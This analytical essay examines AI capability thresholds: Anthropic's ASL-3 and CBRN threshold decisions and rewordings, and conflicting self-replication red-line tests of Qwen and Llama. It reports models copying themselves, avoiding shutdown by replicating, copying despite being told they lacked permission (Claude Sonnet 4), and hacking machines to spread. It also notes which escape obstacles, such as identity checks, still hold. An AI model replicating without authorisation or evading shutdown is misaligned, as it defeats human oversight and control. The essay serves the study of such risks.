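In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because its models' knowledge of these weapons had kept improving, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of its decision as "precautionary and provisional". The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. On the same day Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

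Anthropic avoided the continuum fallacy in this decision. The fallacy would be to argue that, because nobody can tell exactly where significant help begins, there is no reason to treat Opus 4 differently from earlier models. Anthropic treated it differently because it might be dangerous. Readers could still make the opposite error by taking "ASL-3" as a finding that Opus 4 was dangerous and Sonnet 4 was very different. Anthropic had found only that it could rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

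OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with "High" capability in biology, which means the model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it treated the system as High and turned on the safeguards as a precaution. The classification therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT agent had High capability.

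Anthropic used a variation on this method for its AI research threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February, put it below the threshold. Anthropic could easily have ruled out a crossing if the model's test scores had been below certain levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

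Crossing this threshold would have required Anthropic to report how a model with bad goals might do harm and what the company had done to prevent it. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, to avoid depending on a subjective judgement. A developer has much less need to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already done what the threshold would require.

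The promise looks wise given METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, found that Anthropic's report, which relied mainly on the staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The conclusion may still be true, but a survey of a company's own employees is weak evidence for it.

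The next survey was also less reassuring. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that one of 18 employees thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher or engineer, and that four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. For earlier models, such numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the answers with the staff. Anthropic suspected that the same would have happened this time, but it did not hold those discussions.

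Treating a line as crossed is easy to justify when the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic found that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could do the same for higher levels.

### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, partly because preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could say definitely whether they had passed it. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models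 are available by the time such trials finish.

Anthropic blamed the immature science of model evaluation for uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic was right, much of this uncertainty was like that of the mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, and better tests would reduce it.

Anthropic continued to apply safeguards to its own models when it was unsure whether they had crossed a threshold. But it concluded that this uncertainty made for a "weak external case" when it asked other companies and governments to act.

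Anthropic's other reasons were unrelated to ambiguity. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

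Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. The company must publish nonbinding safety goals and publicly grade itself on them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Anthropic hopes that describing the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations will help change public policy.

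Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. His complaint is a serious one about any company that asks people to trust its commitments, and it would be just as serious if the thresholds had been perfectly sharp.

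Perfect tests would not have removed Anthropic's other reasons either. If they had shown that a model needed ASL-4 safeguards, the company might still have been unable to provide the safeguards, and would have had to choose between holding the model back and breaking the policy. Critics of version 3.0 have a stronger case arguing about that choice than dismissing the zone of ambiguity as an excuse.

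Anthropic claimed that unclear evidence about whether models had crossed a threshold would not change the minds of governments that already preferred growth to regulation. That prediction is plausible. Anthropic would have committed the fallacy if it had instead argued that unclear thresholds give nobody a reason to act. A government would be making a bad inference if it reasoned from the same evidence that "nobody can prove that these models have crossed the line, so we have no reason to require safeguards", because a serious possibility of harm can be reason enough.

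### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic did not name the laboratory trial it had supported, but a study published the same month shows that careful research can leave the question open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both worked in a real laboratory on tasks that tested general skills relevant to misuse.

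Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The result does not show that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI help had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI lowered the success rate) to 2.62.

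The participants did this work in the summer of 2025, using the models available then. When the study appeared, Anthropic had just released Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. The age of the models weakens a reassuring result more than it would have weakened an alarming one. If novices had done far better with a 2025 model, we could expect them to do at least as well with its successors, but we can infer little from their failure in 2025 about what they could do with a 2026 model.

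### Rewording the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people who have basic training produce known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Until May 2026, it applied to any model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and use such weapons.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the higher threshold, but conceded that the model met the threshold's wording "under a very literal reading", as Bello reports. Anthropic explained in the system card that Opus 4.7 and many other models make people more productive in general, which significantly helps anyone, including the groups in question. But it had meant the threshold to mark a much larger gain, such as the help a group would get from constant access to one of the world's leading experts. Anthropic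 said it might revise the wording because the literal reading did not match the risk it was concerned about.

Anthropic had some evidence that Opus 4.7 did not provide this larger gain. Nine biology specialists tested the model and scored its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert could offer). Six gave it a 2, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a score between 1 and 2. Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would be a meaningful sign of the higher capability if at least a third of the experts gave a 4, and none did. The one-third cutoff was arbitrary, but a quarter or a half would have led to the same conclusion.

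Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May, changed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later, prints both the old and new thresholds.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
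| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them to create or obtain weapons and use them | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that they can do the whole job without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Point of comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

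Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent" behind the earlier threshold. It believes its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. The Opus 4.7 card supports this account of the intent, noting that the company was measuring something similar to what an earlier version of the policy had described, namely whether a model could bring a team with junior scientific skills close to the level of a world-class state programme.

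*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. It argues that the change raises the bar, and that falling short of the new wording does not show whether a model meets the old one. This is right about the most important phrase, since replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than helping significantly. But the new wording also requires less harm, so a model that could replace such a specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new line. Past verdicts that relied on the old wording's intended meaning carry over, but by Anthropic's own account Opus 4.7 had met that wording when read literally.

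Rewording a vague threshold is not a fallacy. Walton thought it reasonable for someone who proposes a vague criterion to make it more precise, and "significantly help" was too vague for its purpose if it covered nearly any capable chatbot. Anthropic argued that ordinary productivity and the skills of a rare specialist are far apart, even though there are many levels in between. It would have committed the fallacy if it had argued that, because help comes in degrees, no amount of it matters.

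The fixed point of comparison is also an improvement because, like the proposed wait for much stronger models, it stops a developer from avoiding the rule by taking many small steps.

The new wording also has a grey zone. The experts who tested Opus 4.7 found it strongest at the design stage and consistently weaker at later, more practical stages. A future model might replace a specialist in only half the work. Concluding that such a model is safe because the threshold refers to the whole job would be an example of the opposite error. A team that still needs a specialist for one step may be nearly as dangerous as a team that needs none.

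Anthropic had made a similar clarification earlier in 2026. Version 3.0 included a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI, and readers pointed out that this could refer either to the abilities of the models or to the productivity of the researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the abilities. In an informal poll of 130 Anthropic employees, respondents thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. On the reading that Anthropic ruled out, that figure would have put the model over the threshold. The company warned that the figure was very uncertain and that productivity does not translate directly into progress, because research also needs computing power and has diminishing returns. These are good reasons to measure progress rather than productivity.

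### The verdicts since the change

Opus 4.8 was the first model that Anthropic judged by the new wording. Anthropic found it below the higher threshold, mainly because it was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which was also below the threshold. For that reason, the company ran only automated tests and did not ask human experts to try the model. The LessWrong review questioned this shortcut because Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the tests. Anthropic had an explanation for both results. For one of them, it believed its automatic marking had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

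Anthropic has reached much the same conclusions about later models. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, met only the lower threshold, but it added protections for both, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having only the lower capability, and according to its Transparency Hub it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce expertise described in the new wording. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence for that decision, called for new tests and an independent assessment.

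In November Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold as well. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden large improvement.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 below the higher threshold but protected them as though that threshold mattered, which shows that a verdict on a model need not determine what a company does. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that companies make many of their real decisions in this grey area, and asks whether they also need earlier warning levels. Such levels would have unclear cases too, but they could help if each triggered a modest, specific response, such as a new round of tests with human experts.

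### Who may move the line

The French non-profit CeSIA objects to companies judging their own models by thresholds they can rewrite when a result is inconvenient, whatever the new wording says. In a passage that Bello quotes, it writes that a safety floor that each company can move on its own "isn't a floor". This objection doesn't depend on whether the boundary is sharp, because a company could rewrite a perfectly precise threshold just as easily.

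Critics have some grounds for concern. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the Opus 4 release might also have abandoned Anthropic's 2023 promise to work out its tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3.

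A year later, Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold within six weeks of conceding that a model met the threshold's literal text. It issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026.

Anthropic has been open about these changes. It publishes every version of the policy, marks what is new in most of them, and voluntarily drew attention to the literal reading of its threshold. It also said from the start that it would revise the policy as models improved. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

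Openness lets outsiders see that a line has moved, but it doesn't give them a say. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by judging each new model under both the old and new wordings for some time after a change. Readers could then tell whether a model had passed because of its abilities or because of the revision. The harder part of CeSIA's objection would remain while the policy is voluntary, since only a law or a contract could stop the company from rewriting a threshold whenever it wished.

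### A rule for unclear cases

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can still compare the risks of acting and not acting. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* their cost. The developer should apply the safeguards when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Dividing by *H* gives the lowest probability at which they are worth having, which is *C*/*H*.

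Suppose that filters for a model cost $50 million a year, including the time lost by biologists whose harmless questions they block. Suppose also that if the model has crossed the threshold, the filters prevent an average of $2 billion of harm a year, after allowing for how rarely anyone would attempt an attack. The filters are then worth having at any probability above 2.5%. (Both sums are invented.)

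The next table compares this rule with two others. The first puts the burden of proof on whoever wants safeguards, and requires them only if the model is more likely than not to have crossed the line. The second puts the burden on the developer, and requires safeguards unless the probability that the model has crossed the line is below 5%.

| Probability of having crossed | Expected harm prevented | Rule | Burden on those who want safeguards | Burden on the developer |
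|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | No | No | No |
| 3% | $60 million | Yes | No | No |
| 30% | $600 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| 70% | $1.4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 30%, putting the burden on those who want safeguards saves $50 million but gives up $600 million in expected protection, an expected net loss of $550 million. The evidence is the same in every column of that row. Putting the burden on the developer gives the wrong answer at 3%, but that mistake costs only $10 million.

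A rule that requires safeguards at a set probability can also require far too much. Suppose the safeguards cost $3 billion and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the model had crossed the line. They would not be worth having even if it had certainly crossed, but a developer that had to apply them at a 30% probability would spend $3 billion to prevent an expected $600 million of harm. Anthropic had a similar worry about the cost of its higher safety levels, but those levels are for far greater dangers. If the harm were $1 trillion, the same $3 billion would be worth spending at any probability above 0.3%.

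In the spring and summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in line with this rule. They could not rule out a serious danger, and the burden of the safeguards was manageable.

Under this rule, Anthropic also seems to have given up too easily on its case for wider action. Evidence that puts the chance at 30% is weak proof that a model has crossed the threshold, but it may be strong enough to justify filters across the industry. Requiring every developer to have them would cost more in total, but it would also prevent more harm, because an attacker blocked by one company's filters could no longer turn to an unprotected model from another.

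The calculation works only if the threshold is clear enough that a model either has or hasn't crossed it. If experts agree on what a model can do but disagree about whether that counts as "significant help", more testing will not give them a probability. They first have to agree on what the phrase means, which is a good reason to reword the threshold in some way.

The rule also needs honest estimates. The developer pays for the safeguards and loses customers because of them, while other people would suffer most of the harm, so the developer has an incentive to underestimate *p* and *H* and to overestimate *C*. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, even though the rule gives better results when the estimates are accurate. With that burden, the developer will sometimes have to run filters that an impartial judge with perfect information would have left off.

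## The self-replication red line: two laboratories, opposite verdicts

Scientists, officials and campaigners have all proposed a red line that AI systems must never copy themselves, but nobody has the authority to reword it or explain what it means, as Anthropic could with its own threshold. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed this line. Seven months later, another laboratory in the same city tested the same two models and reported that no model had crossed it.

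### Where the line came from

The worry behind the rule is that people might lose the ability to switch a system off. They can stop a program that runs on one machine, but a program that sets up working copies of itself on other machines could be much harder to stop.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on several red lines. The first, in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists wanted developers to be required to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and wanted tests for this to be ready before there was any serious risk of a crossing.

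Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul that May. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministerial statement there, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The statement lists replication without "explicit human approval or permission" among the abilities that could create severe risks.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, at the United Nations General Assembly. Its more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, ask governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. CeSIA, the non-profit that objected to companies moving their own thresholds, runs the campaign with The Future Society. One of their examples of a red line is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human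 authorization. However, the campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

### Two tests of the same models

Both laboratories list Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B among the models they tested, in the versions trained to follow instructions.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested only these two models. They told each model to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, then left it alone. They chose models that anyone can download because a copy of OpenAI's o1, for example, would stop working if OpenAI turned off its servers.

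Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models on a task closer to ordinary work. Each model had to keep an online service responsive when too many requests arrived. The instructions did not mention copying, but starting extra copies is a normal way to handle heavy demand, and the model had the means to do it.

| | Fudan test | Shanghai test |
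|---|---|---|
| Trials | Ten for each model | Ten for each model |
| Instruction | Replicate yourself | Keep an overloaded service healthy |
| Help | Tools and access to its own files; no human help after the start | Tools, permissions and an operations manual; no human help after the start |
| What counted as success | A live, working copy, separate from the original | At least one new working copy |
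| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| What "red line" meant | Copying itself without human help | Unauthorised copying that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure |
| Verdict | Both models crossed | No model crossed |

The models copied themselves slightly more often in the Shanghai test, which cleared them, than in the Fudan test, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. The verdicts differ because the two laboratories define "red line" differently. Both models also crossed Fudan's line in the Shanghai test, but neither crossed Shanghai's line in the Fudan test, because a copy on a laboratory computer does not disrupt anyone's infrastructure.

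The set-ups also differ, which affects what else we can learn. The Fudan test shows that the models could copy themselves when asked, and the Shanghai test shows that they would also do so without a request, at least when copying was an obvious solution to the task.

The verdict that no model crossed the line is weaker than it sounds, because no result in the Shanghai researchers' experiment could have shown that a model had crossed it. They wrote that evaluating their red line was "beyond the scope of current sandboxed benchmarks" and would need large simulations and the judgement of infrastructure engineers.

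They also set a lower "yellow line" as an early warning, using a safety score:

*S* = 1 − *R* × (½*O* + ½*A*).

Here *R* is the share of trials in which the model made at least one copy, *O* is the share in which it made more copies than the task needed, and *A* is its total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score below 0.4 is a warning. If a model never makes more copies than the task needs, *O* is 0 and the score cannot fall below 0.5, even if the model copies itself in every trial. The yellow line therefore detects only excessive copying. Llama never made more copies than the task needed, and its score was at least 0.65. Qwen made too many in every trial, and its score fell below 0.4.

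Even the laboratory's own account of Qwen is inconsistent. The summary places only certain reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication, but the detailed chapter also puts Qwen2.5 72B, which the laboratory does not class as a reasoning model, below the warning score.

Bello cites the two laboratories to show how hard it is to know what AI systems can do. That is a real problem, but the laboratories are a poor example of it because their measurements agree fairly well. Their verdicts differ because they used the same term for different things.

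### What "crossed" suggests

Concluding from the Fudan announcement that Qwen had become a new kind of thing would be the opposite error. It is an easy one to make, because reproduction distinguishes living things from objects like stones, so self-replication sounds like the mark of a natural kind. Pan and colleagues encouraged this reading by warning that such systems could "form an AI species".

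Their own results suggest a less dramatic conclusion. The same Llama model succeeded in five trials and failed in five. In some failures it started a dummy program instead of the language model that the copy needed. The researchers got the systems to avoid a shutdown by copying themselves, and to produce a copy that made another copy, but in both cases people had supplied the instruction. They left harder scenarios, in which a system must first earn money and obtain its own hardware, to future work.

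A larger study by the same team shows that whether a system counts as having "crossed" the line can depend on the number of trials. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each and counted a system as capable if it replicated at least once. Eleven did, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 may also be able to replicate, but only rarely. Success rates generally rose with scores on a general test of language models. The team reported that the ability "emerges" above a certain score, but that may only be roughly the score at which ten trials become enough to detect it.

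Someone could make the same mistake with the Shanghai verdict by taking "no model crossed" to mean that no model did anything worrying. Qwen launched 66 copies over its ten trials, whereas each Claude model completed the task every time with a total of 20.

### Measuring replication by degrees

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides replication into four areas instead of giving a single verdict. The areas are obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. Together they contain 86 tasks in 20 families.

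The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. For example, they could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. This detail is much more useful to a defender than a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" because it shows which obstacles still work. A government worried about replication could start by making sure cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

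Component scores can mislead too. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score above 50%. The institute also scored the components separately, so the results do not show how often a model could complete them all in a row.

The institute has continued to measure performance on simplified replication tasks as a matter of degree, and its first trends report found rapid improvement, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

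Tests in 2026 have been harder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that some openly available models could copy themselves onto deliberately insecure test machines even when they had to gain access on their own. The Shanghai laboratory's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. But it tested newer models and left out the two from the Fudan study, so it cannot settle the earlier disagreement.

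### The case for a yes-or-no line

A set of 20 scores would make a poor treaty, because negotiators need a rule that ministers can understand and every government can apply in the same way. "No AI system may copy itself without permission" is about as simple as such a rule can be. In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a ban on attempts at self-replication "relatively easy to define and check for", at least for simple attempts.

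The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines argue that rival governments can agree on red lines because they share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. They cite the nuclear and biological weapons treaties of the Cold War and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

A simple line is also harder to argue around. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The researchers in the study disagreed about whether red lines would work, and one at a leading company expected checking compliance to be a "nightmare".

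Governments have less practice with this sort of ban than the treaties suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing prohibitions mostly cover how people use AI, not what it can do. Companies have moved away from the self-replication red line. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

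Leaders and officials from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold they have not jointly defined. Bello wants a shared definition and does not claim that none is possible, so this objection does not commit the continuum fallacy. If the Fudan and Shanghai laboratories had both reported to such an institution, one would have called for an emergency meeting and the other would have said none was needed.

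### What two testers would have to agree on

A red line on self-replication would have to specify whether it forbids the ability, the attempt or the act. The IDAIS scientists and the Global Call would rule out systems that *can* copy themselves. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example, an act that a system able to copy itself might never perform. Russell would forbid even failed attempts. The same model could therefore violate one of these rules and comply with another.

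The red line would also have to specify what part people may play. The Fudan researchers asked for a copy but did not help to make it. That crosses the line in the IDAIS statement, which requires both human approval and human assistance. Under the Seoul wording, a tester could argue that the line was not crossed because the researchers had given permission.

A variation on the Shanghai test gives the clearest evidence about permission. The researchers told four models that they were not allowed to use any of the shared computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. Shanghai AI Lab judged Claude Sonnet 4's risk minimal because it never made more copies than it needed, although it would have ranked among the worst models under a rule against unauthorised copying.

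Testers also need a common definition of a copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested whether their models could install a different, smaller model. The Fudan team did not consider this self-replication. The Shanghai researchers counted copies of Claude and GPT-4o that still relied on their developers' servers, which the Fudan team would also have excluded.

Finally, the rule needs a standard test environment and a required success rate. For example, a model could count as having crossed the line if it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. That number would be arbitrary, since one success in 50 would serve about as well, but two laboratories using it would usually reach the same verdict.

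Governments could still be enforcing a line in the wrong place. If "capable of replicating" means what it meant in the Fudan test, the ban proposed by the Global Call would cover models that anyone has been able to download since 2024. Governments would have to decide whether they want to outlaw those models. If they are more worried about a system that spreads across the internet and survives attempts to remove it, they should write that into the rule and test for it.

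## A threshold derived from expected harm: justifying a line where nothing jumps

Two laboratories could agree on what counts as self-replication and on how many attempts each model gets, but if the ability improves smoothly, nothing about it favors one success rate over another as the limit. Expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them, can provide a reason to choose one. Anyone who can estimate how expected harm grows with capability can work out where the benefits of safeguards start to outweigh their drawbacks.

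### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Koessler wrote with Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. For example, it might decide that an AI system must not raise cybercriminals' chance of causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. It then maps how the system's abilities could lead to that damage, and uses the map to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

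Other industries already set limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, even though nothing special happens inside a reactor at that level. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. In the range between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

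AI companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends considering both, but warns that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use alone. Companies should use them, along with expert judgement and the benefits of the ability, to help choose a capability threshold. They should then base most decisions on that threshold, because they can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks.

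### Where safeguards begin to pay

Suppose that *x* measures a system's capability and *h*(*x*) is the harm we expect it to cause in a year without safeguards. The safeguards cost *C* a year and remove a share *r* of the harm. They are worth having when

*r* × *h*(*x*) ≥ *C*.

A developer can make a similar comparison when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but here the comparison determines where the threshold goes.

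Suppose the expected harm *h*(*x*) is 10ˣ million dollars, so that each extra point of capability multiplies it by ten, and that the safeguards cost $40 million and remove 80% of the harm. (All these figures are invented.) The safeguards are then worth their cost once the expected harm reaches $50 million, because 80% of $50 million is $40 million. That happens at *x*\* = log₁₀ 50, or about 1.7.

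The curve has no break at 1.7. Harm grows by about 26% between 1.6 and 1.7, and again between 1.7 and 1.8. A system at 1.71 causes only about $2 million more expected harm a year than one at 1.69. The line is still justified because safeguards cost more than they save for systems well below it, and less than they save for systems well above it.

### What a misplaced line costs

Suppose officials set the line at 1.8, which is 0.1 too high. A system just below it has no safeguards and causes about $63 million of expected harm. Safeguards would have prevented $50 million of that for $40 million, so the mistake costs about $10 million. If the line is at 2.7, a full point too high, a system just below it causes about $500 million of expected harm. Safeguards would have prevented $400 million of that for the same $40 million, so the mistake costs $360 million.

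The total harm also depends on how many systems end up on the wrong side of the line. The last column of the table assumes ten systems in every 0.1 of the scale.

| Position of the line | Net loss for the worst-affected system | Total net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 too low | $36 million | $2.4 billion |
| 0.1 too low | $8 million | $43 million |
| 0.1 too high | $10 million | $50 million |
| 0.2 too high | $23 million | $216 million |
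| 1.0 too high | $360 million | $11.6 billion |

If a line is slightly misplaced, doubling the error roughly quadruples the total loss, because twice as many systems are on the wrong side and each adds about twice as much loss on average. If the line is off by a small distance *d* and there are *n* systems per point of capability, the total loss is about ½ × *n* × *C* × 2.3 × *d*², where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. When the line is much too high, the loss grows faster than the square of the distance.

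The choice among 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 is therefore arbitrary but harmless, since officials would lose little by picking any of them. Pointing this out gives no reason to think that 2.7 would do as well.

Setting the line too low wastes at most $40 million per system, the full price of the safeguards, but the loss from setting it too high has no upper limit. Someone unsure where to set the line should therefore err on the low side. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly recommends a margin of safety, and a larger one for severe and irreversible harms.

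### A common minimum for hacking

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds that would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and that outsiders could check. The project's supervisor was a researcher at CeSIA, the group that objected to safety minimums that companies can change on their own.

For each type of misuse attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the results, and adjust the total for who can use the model.

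For hacking, they start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide it among ten types of attack. They then estimate what would happen if the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For phishing, they assume 16 million extra attempts, a success rate of 12% and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, which comes to $19.2 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

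| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year | If cybercrime now costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

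They compare these sums with $1 billion, a figure California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. To reduce $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what a public service allows. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for a single incident and theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

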